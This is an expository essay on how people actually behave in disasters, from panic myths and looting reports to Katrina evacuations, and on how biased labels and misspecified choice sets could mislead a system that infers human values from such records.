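Survivors may describe a scene as panic even when they helped others escape. In 1999, American Airlines Flight 1420 overran a runway in Little Rock, broke open and caught fire, and 11 of the 145 people aboard died. One survivor said that "panic set in" when the plane stopped. Clarke, citing the accident report, writes that the same man helped widen a hole in the fuselage and let a flight attendant and six to eight others out before him.

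### Why people help

Researchers disagree about why people in danger cooperate. *Everyone for themselves?* (Drury, Cocking and Reicher, 2009) describes two older accounts in which ordinary social life continues during an emergency. In the first, people under threat seek out those they know, whose presence calms them. In the second, people keep following everyday roles and rules, so a waitress looks after her tables and a young man makes way for an old one.

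Other sociologists argue that new norms emerge on the spot. People in an unfamiliar situation watch each other and work out what behavior is now acceptable. They may settle on helping, but also on sitting still or on grabbing what they can, the possibility Johnson considered.

Drury and colleagues propose that a common threat can turn strangers into a group. They start from self-categorization theory, according to which people sometimes think of themselves as individuals and sometimes as members of a group. When they think of themselves as members, they care about the other members, even strangers. Passengers on a commuter train usually ignore each other, but if the carriage breaks loose, they share the danger and may begin to think of themselves as "we."

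These accounts differ most in what they imply about who gets help:

| Account | Who should get help | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing ties | Family and friends; a crowd of strangers in an unfamiliar place should panic | Widespread help among strangers |
| Existing roles and rules | Those whom a job or ordinary manners would favor | Risky help that no role or everyday rule calls for |
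| Emerging norms | Whoever the crowd comes to think deserves it, possibly nobody | Little, unless someone can say beforehand which norm will emerge |
| Shared identity | Anyone who seems to be in the same danger | Equal help from people who felt no unity with the crowd |

### Tests of the rival accounts

Drury and colleagues interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies, including sinking ships, football stadium disasters and a hotel fire. They classed the 12 people who clearly described unity with strangers as high in identification, and the other nine as low. Eight of the 12 said they had helped someone, compared with three of the nine. The 12 also recalled 34 instances of other people helping, compared with 14 recalled by the nine. Most of this help went to people who were not friends or relatives.

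This fits the shared-identity explanation, but the sample is tiny. If two more people in the low group had reported helping and one fewer in the high group, the proportions would have been almost equal. The researchers found most of their interviewees through newspaper advertisements, and some were describing events from decades earlier. Each person also reported on both unity and help, so someone who remembered the event warmly might have reported more of both. Drury and colleagues partly guard against boasting by also asking about help that people received or saw. The evidence on selfishness was mixed, with four people in each group saying they had seen survivors act selfishly toward others.

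Behavior at the Supper Club also suggests that ties and roles shape what people do. Young compiled data on 1,448 of those present from 344 police statements and maps of people's escape routes. Many people left with their companions or searched for them first, and parents spoke most about looking for their children. Table staff went back for the people at "their" tables. By contrast, seven employees mentioned fetching their purses but not helping patrons. Several served cocktails and one was a cashier, so they may not have had their own tables to look after.

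Many people helped strangers once their own group was safe. Firefighters who had come to the club as guests went back in without protective equipment, and doctors and nurses who had been dining together treated the injured in a chapel on the grounds. Existing ties cannot explain this. Professional roles might, and so could a shared identity, but the police did not ask people whether they felt united with the crowd.

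In the questionnaires, 76 percent of respondents said an employee had helped them get out. The share among everyone in the building was probably lower, because people who received help were more likely to survive and answer. Suppose 50 of 100 people in danger get help, and 45 of them survive, compared with 15 of the other 50. Then 75 percent of the 60 survivors will report getting help, although only 50 percent of the original group got it.

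Young also built a computer simulation of the evacuation. In the first version, staff did not direct patrons to exits, and nobody left through the kitchen, although 189 people in her data had done so. When she let staff tell people about exits, an average of 79 used the kitchen, and average deaths fell from 635 to 335, still about twice the real number. This is some evidence that directions from staff mattered. But almost nobody in the improved version used another exit that 159 people had used, so the model had other problems.

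The most demanding recent test is a study of a disaster that even critics of the panic idea had treated as an exception. On March 3, 1943, 173 people died in a crush on the stairs of London's Bethnal Green underground station, which served as an air-raid shelter. The official inquiry said that people had mistaken British anti-aircraft rockets for German bombs and lost their self-control. In *Beyond ‘stampedes’*, Barr, Drury and colleagues (2023) re-examined all 85 declassified transcripts from the inquiry.

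Only two witnesses said they had mistaken the rockets for bombs. Most of those best placed to see the first fall did not connect it with a surge after the rockets, and several witnesses said the trouble started before the rockets were fired. People also had good reason to hurry. They expected a reprisal because Britain had just bombed Berlin, and debris from the British guns could kill them. They could not see from the top of a dark staircase that people had fallen at the bottom, and they were used to a crowd at the entrance.

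Families came down together and tried to protect their children. One woman and her mother ran from a cinema to the Bethnal Green shelter, although another shelter was closer, partly because the mother was worried about her other daughter, who was about to have a baby. The account based on existing ties would predict this, and most of the care that Barr and colleagues describe took place within families. That care also contributed to the deaths, because people kept pressing forward partly to get their relatives to safety.

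The witnesses tended to see panic in others. Twelve people with a role in managing the crowd used the word about those seeking shelter, and six shelter seekers used it about the people in charge. Barr and colleagues set out to test criticisms of the panic explanation, and one person did the coding, so another reader might weigh some passages differently. But the order of events, which depends little on the coding, is strong evidence against the inquiry's account.

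In *Are we in this together?*, a group of psychologists and computer scientists (Kordoni, Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues, 2023) collected 200 remarks that survivors recalled from real emergencies and trained a program to tell whether a remark expressed a shared identity. A rescue drone using this program could ask a survivor who talks in terms of "we" to help an injured person nearby, and call professional rescuers if the survivor seems to be acting alone. In simulations, this drone evacuated more people than two versions that ignored identity. But the simulations were built on the assumption that people with a shared identity are more likely to help, so they cannot show that this is true.

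### Looting, blame and the edges of the group

Quarantelli reports that looting is very rare in ordinary community disasters, that outsiders do most of the looting that occurs, and that crime rates almost always drop. The drop in crime is weaker evidence than it seems, because the police have other work after a disaster and many owners are not there to report thefts. But he also reports that people give away far more than looters could take, which underreporting would not explain.

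People behave differently in riots than in disasters. During riots in several American cities in the 1960s, local people looted shops openly and in groups. The riots were dangerous and confusing, like disasters, but many residents saw the police and shopkeepers as opponents rather than as people facing the same threat.

People may also behave differently in some catastrophes. Quarantelli uses that word for events that go far beyond disrupting one community, and he thinks they differ from disasters in kind as well as size. A later review, *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities*, concludes that mass looting can occur in a catastrophe if other social conditions encourage it. It also limits the claim that looting is rare to typical disasters in Western-type societies and says it is unclear how common looting is elsewhere.

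Disaster Research Center teams worked in Japan, Chile, Iran and Yugoslavia, among other places, and Quarantelli and Dynes were more impressed by the similarities than by the differences. But the typical case behind their conclusions was a sudden disaster in an American city, so the evidence has a real gap. Residents of such a city can usually expect outside help within days, which makes it easier to share food and water. It would be risky to assume the same behavior where people expect no help at all.

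Disasters with a human cause can also divide people. After an oil spill or a chemical leak, residents may argue for years over who was to blame, who was harmed and who should receive compensation. Sociologists sometimes call the result a "corrosive community." Neighbors may even disagree about whether there is a danger, in which case it probably won't unite them.

People who help in an emergency may help only those they see as part of their own group, which can be a few friends or the whole crowd. Drury and colleagues interviewed a woman who had been at a Brighton beach party in 2002, where about 250,000 people turned up and many feared a crush as the tide came in. She had not felt threatened by the tide. She felt close to the five or six friends she had come with, but said of everyone else that "it was like the others were the enemy." A survivor of the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster,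 by contrast, said that people stopped being supporters of one team or the other and "were just people."

### From cooperation to altruism

The field evidence has faults, but it makes it reasonable to expect people to cooperate when they face a threat together. People in a burning building, for example, usually don't abandon their companions. This does not by itself show that people are altruistic, in the sense of caring a great deal about the welfare of others in general.

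Some orderly behavior does not require altruism. If a doorway is jammed, pushing may slow everyone down, including the person who pushes. Someone who cares only about himself could therefore wait his turn, and he would look just like someone being considerate.

Much of the help also goes to particular people, such as a son, a friend or the couple at table nine. If Drury and colleagues are right, concern for strangers depends on whether the helper currently sees them as part of the same group. A reward function that gives the welfare of strangers one fixed weight would then overstate that concern at the beach party or understate it at the stadium. How long the wider concern lasts after the danger has passed is a separate question.

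An act of help sets only a lower limit on how much the helper cares, as with the father who went back into the fire, and that limit is low when the helper risks little. Drury and colleagues counted sharing water and giving encouragement as help. Everyone in a crowd could do these things even if they valued a stranger's life at less than a tenth of their own.

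## How officials and news media misread the public

A learner would mostly have police logs, incident codes, arrest records and news stories, and rarely the kind of interviews disaster sociologists collect. The people who wrote these records had already decided what to call the behavior, and their choice of words can change what a learner infers. A learner that had only the grand jury's verdict on the Beverly Hills Supper Club fire would conclude that the victims died because they panicked, even though the police interviews describe people lining up at the exits.

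Such mistakes might be tolerable if the people who write the records had no particular expectations about the public. Surveys suggest that they do.

### What responders and the public expect

For *Unraveling myths*, Alkalai Tavori and Adini surveyed 516 Israeli first responders (police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews) and 504 members of the public in early 2024, asking whether they agreed with 25 statements about behavior in disasters. The table shows, for six of the statements, the percentage of each group that agreed.

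| Statement | First responders | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Panic is common during disasters | 90.1 | 83.7 |
| Massive law enforcement is needed | 89.0 | 78.2 |
| People in a mass evacuation behave selfishly | 81.0 | 80.8 |
| Looting is common | 53.1 | 52.6 |
| Disasters amplify solidarity | 84.5 | 74.8 |
| The public rescues most survivors | 57.9 | 49.4 |

Among the responders, 69.1 percent had direct experience of disasters, and 63.7 percent had trained for them in the past five years. Even so, they agreed on average with 13.1 of the 19 statements that the researchers class as misconceptions, compared with 12.8 for the public.

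The answers about panic are hard to interpret because anyone who takes the word to mean fear would be right to agree. The difference between the groups is also unreliable, since their average scores on the five-point scale were almost the same (4.18 and 4.15). The statement about evacuations is a better test because it describes behavior. Its example of selfishness is ignoring the needs of everyone outside one's family, and about four in five people in each group agreed with the statement.

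Many responders also held beliefs that seem to conflict. Since 81 percent agreed that people behave selfishly in evacuations and 84.5 percent that disasters increase solidarity, at least 65 percent must have agreed with both. They may expect selfishness during the escape and solidarity afterwards.

Alkalai Tavori and Adini acknowledge that the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, less than four months before the survey, may have influenced the answers. The responders also recruited each other, so they may not be typical.

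An earlier British survey found more skepticism among professionals. Drury, Novelli and Stott, in *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies* (2013), questioned 448 people, including police officers, civilian safety professionals and football stewards. They measured agreement that crowds panic on a seven-point scale, with 4 as neutral. The police averaged 4.07, the safety professionals 3.86, the stewards, who have much less training, 5.77, and the public 5.30. But the police agreed that emotion overcomes reason in a crowd and that false rumors spread easily. All the groups agreed that survivors cooperate.

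Alkalai Tavori and Adini also summarize research from Japan and Germany. Japanese municipal disaster officials believed somewhat less than the public did that people panic in disasters, as in Britain, so the Israeli responders may be unusual. In Berlin, 62.3 percent of residents expected most people to panic, but at most 11 percent expected to panic themselves. If their predictions about themselves are accurate, most residents overestimated how many others would panic.

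### From beliefs to decisions

Beliefs about panic do more harm when people act on them. In the British survey, people who believed more strongly in mass panic were more likely to favor restricting information, and this belief accounted for 19 percent of the variation in their answers. Belief in civil disorder accounted for 23 percent of the variation in support for coercion. However, every group on average opposed restricting information, the police most strongly. Drury and colleagues also note that a questionnaire cannot show whether people act on these beliefs in a real emergency.

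Hinata, Rohde and Templeton interviewed three firefighters and three paramedics in the UK for *Balancing Safety and Information* (2026). One firefighter described looking for a line between reassuring people and telling them too much. Another said he tells people something because those who get no information "will make it up." A paramedic said he tells bystanders what will happen next but doesn't really take questions.

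Not all of this reflects a low opinion of the public. The responders also worried that relatives might see upsetting details on social media, and they had to protect confidential information.

Six interviews can show how some responders reason, but not how common that reasoning is. Even if all six had agreed on something, it would be weak evidence that nearly all responders do. If only 60 percent of responders held a view, six chosen at random would all hold it about 5 percent of the time. These six were volunteers rather than a random sample, all were men, and they discussed routine fires and medical incidents rather than disasters.

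### Elite panic

People usually accuse the public, not those in charge, of panicking. *Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) proposes that elites can fear panic, cause panic, or panic themselves. "Elite panic" has since become a common name for the fear, error or overreaction of officials and other powerful people in a disaster. Clarke and Chess describe their argument as "evocative, not definitive," so it is better to treat their proposal as a list of things to look for than as a finding about how often each happens.

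Officials' fear of panic is the easiest misreading to document. *Whose crisis?* reports interviews with German public health officers, medical staff and others about the 2009 flu pandemic. Every group worried that the public might panic, although some of the behavior they feared never occurred. According to *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making*, a research review, this fear leads authorities to restrict information, delay warnings or conceal the scale of a disaster.

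Officials could also cause panic by trying to prevent it. Suppose they learn at noon that a dam may fail, but say nothing because they fear a stampede. At six o'clock they order everyone to leave, when the water is an hour away and only one road is still open. The delay helps create two of Quarantelli's conditions for panic, a sudden threat and an escape route that is about to close. If drivers then force each other off the road, the police will record what the drivers did, but probably not that officials waited six hours to warn them.

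Officials who send too many soldiers or hold back a warning are not panicking in the sociologists' sense, because they are not fleeing. Anyone who objects to calling a frightened crowd "panicked" should also object to using the word for a frightened governor. Critics who say that elites panic usually mean that officials based a bad decision on rumor or on a low opinion of the public, which is still a serious failure.

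### New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck on August 29, 2005, and flooded much of New Orleans. *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006) examined two weeks of coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the New Orleans *Times-Picayune*. It found that the first reports of devastation soon gave way to stories about looters and violent criminals, and later to comparisons with a war zone.

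News organizations reported multiple murders and the rape of children in the Superdome, the stadium where many residents had taken shelter, but these reports later proved groundless. Reporters mostly had not seen the violence they described. Some of the claims came from officials, which made them seem better supported than they were. On September 2, for example, the *New York Times* quoted the police superintendent as saying that armed thugs had taken control of the convention center.

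The coverage also described the same act differently depending on who did it. In a widely circulated set of photographs, captions described Black residents as "looting" goods and white residents as "finding" supplies. A learner that used the captions would infer that the Black residents had little respect for property and that the white residents were in need, mistaking the caption writers' assumptions for facts about the people photographed.

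These stories affected the rescue. Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, had first made search and rescue the top priority. Within three days of the storm, she and the mayor ordered police to pursue lawbreakers instead. Tierney and colleagues argue that this directly reduced stranded people's chances of survival, though they do not estimate how many died as a result. They also think curfews and suspicion of anyone moving around the city probably made it harder for neighbors to help each other.

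By September 13, 2005, the military had sent more than 72,000 troops to the region hit by Hurricane Katrina, the largest deployment for a natural disaster in US history. The damage was enormous and troops also carried out rescues, so the number alone does not show overreaction. Their treatment of survivors is stronger evidence. At the convention center, military police searched hundreds of evacuees for weapons, drugs and alcohol before sending them back inside to wait for buses.

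Tierney and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. They chose reports they considered typical and did not count how many stories used each framing. They do not claim that nobody looted. When they wrote, there were no solid data on how much looting had occurred or how it compared with the city's usual level of crime.

Large-scale looting does sometimes follow a hurricane. It broke out on the island of St. Croix after Hurricane Hugo in 1989. The storm had destroyed most buildings, the government had almost stopped functioning, and nobody knew when help would come. St. Croix also had high crime and sharp class divisions before the storm. Tierney and colleagues see parallels with New Orleans, where people may have reasonably concluded that they were on their own. So the newspapers could have been right that many people took things from shops, but wrong about why they did it and about the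 murders.

### How an expectation produces its own evidence

Officials' expectations about the public can affect where they send police, which affects what officers record. The records can then seem to confirm the expectations.

Suppose a city has two districts, East and West, and each has 50 thefts in the week after a flood. The police chief expects looting in East, so she sends 80 of her 100 officers there and 20 to West. Each officer in a district raises the chance that a theft there leads to an arrest by half a percentage point. The police therefore make 20 arrests in East, for 40 percent of the thefts, and 5 in West, for 10 percent.

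The records now show four times as much looting in East, although the districts are identical. If the chief divides her officers according to past arrests, she will send 80 to East after the next flood too. If she had started with a 60–40 split, the arrests would also have split 60–40, so the data would appear to support whatever she believed at the beginning.

A lack of looting can also support the belief that disasters lead to looting. Tierney and colleagues write that journalists often report that the National Guard has arrived to prevent looting. If no looting follows, people credit the Guard, although there would probably have been none anyway. Testing whether the Guard made a difference would require comparing similar places with and without troops.

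The same problem arises in a single conversation. A firefighter who tells a crowd very little and sees it stay calm may conclude that saying little worked, but he never finds out how the crowd would have behaved if he had explained the danger. Alkalai Tavori and Adini suggest that responders keep their beliefs despite experience partly because they seldom get prompt feedback on their judgments, and partly because people tend to notice and remember what fits their existing beliefs.

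The expectation of looting can also change how the public behaves. Tierney and colleagues note that some residents ignore evacuation warnings because they want to protect their homes from looters. The woman who stayed in the hurricane town might have been one of them. If so, a learner with only her phone's location data could wrongly infer that she stayed because she loved her house, when she stayed because she believed a myth about her neighbors.

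### Label bias

Label bias is systematic error in how people describe or classify behavior. It can make a record misleading even if the record covers every event.

Suppose observers who expect panic describe 1,000 emergency scenes, and people panic in 20 of them, in the strict sense of fleeing at others' expense. The observers report panic in 90 percent of those 20 scenes and in 30 percent of the other 980, perhaps because people there are running or screaming.

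| | Scenes | Labeled "panic" |
|---|---|---|
| Panic | 20 | 18 |
| No panic | 980 | 294 |
| Total | 1,000 | 312 |

Only 18 of the 312 panic labels, or about 6 percent, are right. The observers are good at spotting panic, but it is so rare that their false alarms far outnumber the real cases. A learner that relied on the labels would estimate the rate of panic at 31 percent instead of 2 percent.

This would greatly distort the learner's estimate of people's values. Suppose it uses the noisy-rational model with β = 1 and treats each scene as one choice between escaping considerately and escaping at others' expense. If people choose the considerate option 98 percent of the time, its reward must be higher by about 3.9. The observers' labels mark only 69 percent of choices as considerate, which gives an estimated gap of about 0.8 and makes people's concern for each other appear roughly a fifth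 as strong as it is.

More scenes labeled the same way would not help, but the learner could correct the estimate if it had the observers' rate for each kind of mistake. If *p* is the true rate of panic, the share of scenes labeled as panic is 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.312 gives *p* = 0.02, which is the true rate.

However, the correction is very sensitive to the error rates. If the learner used a false-alarm rate of 25 percent for calm scenes instead of the correct 30 percent, it would estimate the rate of panic at 9.5 percent, almost five times too high. To measure the error rates well, someone would have to check a sample of the scenes independently, for example by comparing the labels with video.

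Label bias can also make groups that behave the same way look different. Suppose people in a richer neighborhood also panic in 2 percent of scenes, but a second set of observers there wrongly reports panic in only 10 percent of the remaining scenes. These observers would report panic in 11.6 percent of all scenes, compared with 31.2 percent in the first neighborhood. A learner would conclude that people in the first neighborhood are nearly three times as likely to abandon each other. The captions from New Orleans could mislead it in the same way.

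Some labels for what people do also imply why they did it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people described extra shopping as "panic buying." Ntontis, Vestergren and colleagues, in *Is it really "panic buying"?*, note the criticism that this phrase blames people's psychological weakness and ignores other possible causes. A woman who expects to stay indoors for two weeks has a good reason to buy two weeks' worth of pasta. Writing that she "panic bought" ten packets, rather than that she "bought" them, assumes her motive without asking her.

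Managers can also use the label "mass panic" to shift blame onto the crowd after a disaster, as Drury and colleagues point out. A learner should therefore be especially wary of the term in reports by organizations that might be at fault, such as the owner of a building with locked exits.

It would also be unsafe for a learner to replace these records with simulated emergencies. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* finds the idea of mass panic in computer simulations as well as in news reports and some official guidance. If programmers assume that crowds panic, the simulated crowds will panic, and the learner will discover nothing new about people.

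### Do responders see what sociologists miss?

Responders could reasonably object that they know more than sociologists about how people behave in emergencies. They arrive during the emergency, whereas researchers usually come later and rely on survivors, who may not admit to pushing others. Responders may also go more often to the sudden, confined emergencies in which panic is most likely. If so, they could be right about the scenes they attend even though panic is rare overall.

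Surveys give little sign that responders with more experience of emergencies believe in panic more, as we would expect if their belief came from seeing it. In Britain, Drury and colleagues found no differences in belief between people who had been in several mass emergencies, one or two, or none, although only 183 of the 448 respondents gave usable answers about their experience. In Israel, 13.4 percent of people with direct experience agreed with at least 17 of the 19 misconceptions, compared with 16.3 percent of those without. These comparisons cover disasters in general, so responders may still learn something about nightclub fires that others don't know.

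Responders' observations can also be accurate but incomplete. Barr, Drury and colleagues studied crowds that fled from attacks that were not happening. Cooperation was only sporadic, and some people ran or hid because they saw others running. The people in the crowd knew about recent terrorist attacks and took the others' fear as a sign of danger, but an officer who watched them might well have written "panic." They were mistaken about the threat, but that doesn't mean they didn't care about the people around them.

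The Israeli responders were more likely than other people to believe that disasters increase solidarity and that the public rescues most survivors, and both beliefs agree with the field research. Their experience may well have taught them how much people help, even if it did not change what they say about panic.

Responders' reports are therefore worth keeping. A learner could use them more safely if responders followed the advice Swartz gave after the Supper Club fire and described what people did. "Two men pushed past a woman on the stairs, and one came back for her" is useful evidence about what those men valued, and most of it would be lost if the report gave only an incident code for panic.

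## When the better option was not available

An accurate account of what people did can still mislead a learner if it leaves out what else they could have done. After Hurricane Katrina, Michael Brown, the head of the US disaster agency, attributed much of the death toll to people who "chose not to leave." They did stay, but staying was a choice only for those who had a way to leave and knew about it.

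### How observers judged the people who stayed

*Why Did They “Choose” to Stay?* (Stephens, Hamedani and colleagues, 2009) compared how outsiders saw the people who stayed with how those people saw themselves. The 461 outside observers were 144 relief workers, who had spent an average of 3.5 weeks in the area, and 317 adults and students who had followed events from a distance.

Each observer read about two survivors, K and D. Both were friendly, responsible and hardworking, and lived with a spouse and two children. K had resources and went to stay with a friend in another state. D lacked resources, had no close friends or family outside the danger area, and did not leave. The observers rated how much sense each survivor's behavior made "given the situation," from 1 (not at all) to 4 (a lot). K's behavior averaged 3.87 and D's 2.65.

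D's score is slightly above the middle of the scale, which is low for someone with nowhere to go. K and D differed in both their resources and their actions, so the ratings don't show what observers would have thought of someone who had a friend to go to but stayed.

The observers also gave three words to describe the people who left and three for those who stayed. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that included each theme.

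| Theme | Leavers | Stayers |
|---|---|---|
| Lacking resources, such as money or transport | 11 | 52 |
| Smart | 28 | 0 |
| Prepared | 21 | 0 |
| Inflexible, such as stubborn | 6 | 27 |
| Stupid | 0 | 15 |
| Passive, such as lazy or helpless | 3 | 9 |

Stephens and colleagues conclude that observers looked down on the stayers despite knowing why many could not leave. That is probably true of some observers, but the percentages are also consistent with one group mentioning poverty and a different group calling the stayers stubborn. Relief workers described the stayers a little less negatively than the other observers.

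The insults "stubborn" and "passive" suggest different values. A stubborn person strongly prefers to stay, while a passive one has no strong preference or doesn't act on one. A learner that relied on such descriptions would draw one of these conclusions about people who may simply have had no car.

### How the stayers explained themselves

Three months after the storm, Stephens and colleagues interviewed 79 survivors, of whom 38 had left beforehand and 41 had stayed. Everyone who left owned a vehicle, compared with 54 percent of those who stayed. On average, those who stayed had about half the income ($19,500 a year, compared with $35,000) and twice as many children.

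The researchers then counted how many interviews in each group touched on certain themes. These are some of the percentages:

| Theme | Leavers | Stayers |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment to home | 26 | 17 |
| Choice | 50 | 22 |
| Planning ahead | 84 | 27 |
| Underestimating the hurricane | 58 | 88 |
| Connection to others | 21 | 66 |
| Caring for others | 16 | 37 |
| Being strong | 21 | 49 |
| Faith | 24 | 51 |

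In the interviews, the stayers mentioned attachment to their homes no more often than the leavers did. The stayers talked much more about other people, and one said, "we're stronger together." A learner that saw only who stayed might infer that the stayers were especially attached to their homes, which the interviews don't support.

Stephens and colleagues explain the contrast with two ideas of what it means to act well. The first, which is common among middle-class white Americans, is to pursue personal goals and take control of one's surroundings. The second is to respond to what others need and adjust to circumstances that can't be changed. Observers who knew only the first idea would think that a woman who prayed, kept her sons calm and shared food with the neighbors was doing nothing.

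However, the interviewers asked people what happened before, during and after the hurricane, so a woman who talked about looking after her neighbors may have been describing what she did once the water rose, rather than why she had stayed. More than half of the stayers also owned a vehicle, so a lack of vehicles can't fully explain why people stayed.

Stephens and colleagues suggest that relief workers should have asked what the people who stayed could do with the resources they had. A learner has to answer the same question before it can infer anything from the fact that they stayed.

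### Choice set misspecification

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when a learner is mistaken about which options a person was choosing among. In the paper's example, a shop sells two packets of peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both packets infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

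They sort these mistakes by how the learner's list of options differs from the real one, and by whether the person could take the best option on either list. "Best" means best by the person's own values.

| Class | Learner's mistake | Best option really available? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Omits real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
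| B2 | Adds options the person lacked | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.059 |

There is no class B1, because a learner that only omits options cannot have listed one the person lacked.

The regret figures come from a simulation on four grids of 20 by 20 squares, some of them containing lava. A simulated person started in one corner and could earn a reward by reaching the opposite one. For each class, Freedman and colleagues generated 24 pairs of lists, one real and one assumed. The person took the best path on the real list. From that path, the learner inferred how the person felt about lava and about taking longer, using the noisy-rational formula with the assumed list as the choice set. It then planned its own route. Regret is how much worse that route scored on the person's true reward function than the route of a learner that knew the real list. A negative figure means that the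 mistake led to a better route.

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong list often did no harm. The averages for A1 and A2 cancel out because swapping the two lists turns one class into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that such mistakes do no harm on average if the person would pick the same option from either list and the learner is equally likely to err in either direction. Errors seem unlikely to be that balanced in an evacuation, because a developer who has a car and a credit card will more often assume poor households have options they lack than overlook options they have.

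The damage was greatest in B3, where regret reached 24.7 in one case. Suppose a person can choose between only two bad paths and takes the one with slightly less lava. The learner's list includes that path and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the worse path the person rejected. The chosen path is the longest on the list and has the most lava, so the learner infers that the person likes lava and long walks, when in fact they dislike both.

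Freedman and colleagues note that the same reversal can't happen in B2 if the person had more than one option, because the learner's list then includes something worse that the person turned down. But a family with no way out has only one option, which is to stay. If the family wanted to leave, and the learner lists both "stay" and "leave," then what the family did is the worst item on the list. This situation is common in a flood, although it looks like a minor exception in the grid experiment.

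### Should the learner's list be long or short?

A learner will sometimes get the list of available options wrong, so it matters which mistake is safer. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a long list, since this makes the harmless class A2 more likely and the harmful class B3 less likely.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend that a robot learning from people underestimate the options they had. In one example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright but is clumsy with the controls, and even the best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. A robot that assumes the person could have made any movement concludes that the person wanted to spill it. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, if people always choose the best option they have, a learner that overestimates their options can become certain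 of the wrong reward function, while one that underestimates them will at worst learn nothing.

For evacuations, the short list of options seems safer. The advice to use a long list works when the best option really was available, but a family without transport could not leave. A learner that lists only "stay" correctly learns nothing about the family's values from the fact that they stayed.

A learner that assumes a short list of options also ignores the choices of people who could have left. Jonnavittula and Losey reduce this problem by comparing what a person did with similar or simpler things that the person could plainly have done. Suppose the family carried the grandfather upstairs when they could have left him downstairs. The learner can infer that they wanted to keep him out of the water. It doesn't need to know whether they could have left town.

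Watching people for longer does not reliably reveal their options, because people seldom take the ones they dislike. Jonnavittula and Losey give the example of someone who can either tilt a cup or flip it over, and who strongly prefers tilting (β = 5, with a reward gap of 1). A robot that watches 50 demonstrations has at most a 29 percent chance of seeing the cup flipped. A family may face only one or two hurricanes in a decade, which gives an observer far fewer chances to see the options it rejects.

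### Two districts with the same preference

A wrong list of the options people had can also make groups with the same values look different. For example, two hypothetical districts, Riverside and Hilltop, have 200 households each, and in both, four in five households leave before a hurricane if they can. But 120 households in Riverside have no way to leave, compared with 10 in Hilltop.

| | Riverside | Hilltop |
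|---|---|---|
| Could not leave | 120 | 10 |
| Could leave, and left | 64 | 152 |
| Could leave, but stayed | 16 | 38 |
| Total who stayed | 136 | 48 |

With β = 1 and two options, the noisy-rational formula makes the reward gap between leaving and staying equal to the natural logarithm of the number who left divided by the number who stayed. A learner that assumes everyone could leave gets:

```
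Riverside:  ln(64 / 136)  = −0.75
Hilltop:    ln(152 / 48)  =  1.15
```

It concludes that people in Riverside prefer to stay and people in Hilltop prefer to leave. If it counts only the households that could leave, the difference disappears:

```
Riverside:  ln(64 / 16)   =  1.39
Hilltop:    ln(152 / 38)  =  1.39
```

The naive estimate for Hilltop is somewhat too low, but the one for Riverside has the wrong sign. Combining the districts doesn't help. In total, 216 households left and 184 stayed, a gap of 0.16, which makes the city's residents look almost indifferent to the hurricane. If the city used the naive estimates to decide where to send buses, it would send them to Hilltop, where nearly everyone already had a way to leave.

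### Absent, unknown and ruled out by duty

In the example, a household either can leave or can't. Real households fail to leave for reasons that a learner should treat differently.

In earlier hurricanes, many better-off residents of New Orleans had moved to the upper floors of downtown hotels. The Social Science Research Council's *Leaving New Orleans* reports that, as Katrina approached, hotel officials refused them rooms and encouraged them to leave. A record that lists only "left" and "stayed" would not show that the hotels had been an option or that they no longer were.

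It can be hard to tell whether an option is unavailable or only expensive. A family with $100 until payday can buy gas to evacuate, but may then have nothing left for food. If the learner treats leaving as impossible, it learns nothing from the family's staying, but if it treats leaving as possible, it has to account for the risk of going hungry, or it will mistake poverty for a weak desire to be safe.

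People can also have an option without knowing they need it. The Eaton fire broke out near Los Angeles at 6:18 p.m. on January 7, 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Report Shows Fire Shifted Toward West Altadena Hours Before Official Accounts* (2025), the county ordered people out of east Altadena within about an hour, but issued no order for west Altadena until after 3 a.m. Eighteen people died there. Someone asleep in west Altadena at 2 a.m. may have had a car outside and an open road, but had not decided to stay.

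Officials and journalists disagree about the warnings. WBHM's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* describes an outside review that found delays and an Associated Press analysis that found that evacuation orders reached some neighborhoods long after houses had burned. A review published by Los Angeles County concludes that commanders did not delay the orders, given that they had no live aerial information about the fire. This dispute is mostly about blame, but a learner needs to know when a warning reached each household, whether or not anyone could have sent it sooner.

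Not knowing about an option is different from misjudging it. A man who hears the evacuation order but expects a mild storm knows he can leave, so the learner should keep leaving in his choice set and correct for his beliefs about the storm.

Finally, someone may be able to leave only by abandoning a person who can't. Anthony Mitchell Sr., an amputee who used a wheelchair, died in the Eaton fire with his son Justin, who had cerebral palsy and needed help to get out of bed. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that they couldn't escape on their own and were waiting for an ambulance. But in NPR's *A pitmaster and dedicated father died alongside his son waiting for help* (2025), another son, Anthony Jr., said his father had a prosthetic leg and suggested he could have moved by himself. "He wasn't going to leave my younger brother," Anthony Jr. said.

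Both accounts can be true. The two men could not get out together, but the father may have been able to go alone. A learner that models his options as only "stay" or "leave" cannot represent this. It needs separate options for leaving with Justin, which was impossible, and leaving without him, which the father may have refused.

If "leave without Justin" is removed from the list of options because such a father would never consider it, the learner learns nothing from his refusal, which is the best evidence of what he valued. If he could have left alone, his staying suggests that he ranked being with his son above his own safety. How much danger he knowingly accepted depends on whether he still expected the ambulance. Anthony Jr. thought the father probably knew that nobody was coming and was trying to keep the family calm.

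A duty can come from a job as well as a family. A nurse may stay because her patients need her, or because the hospital would dismiss her for leaving. We can infer much about her concern for her patients only in the first case, because the threat of dismissal could keep her there even if she cared little about them.

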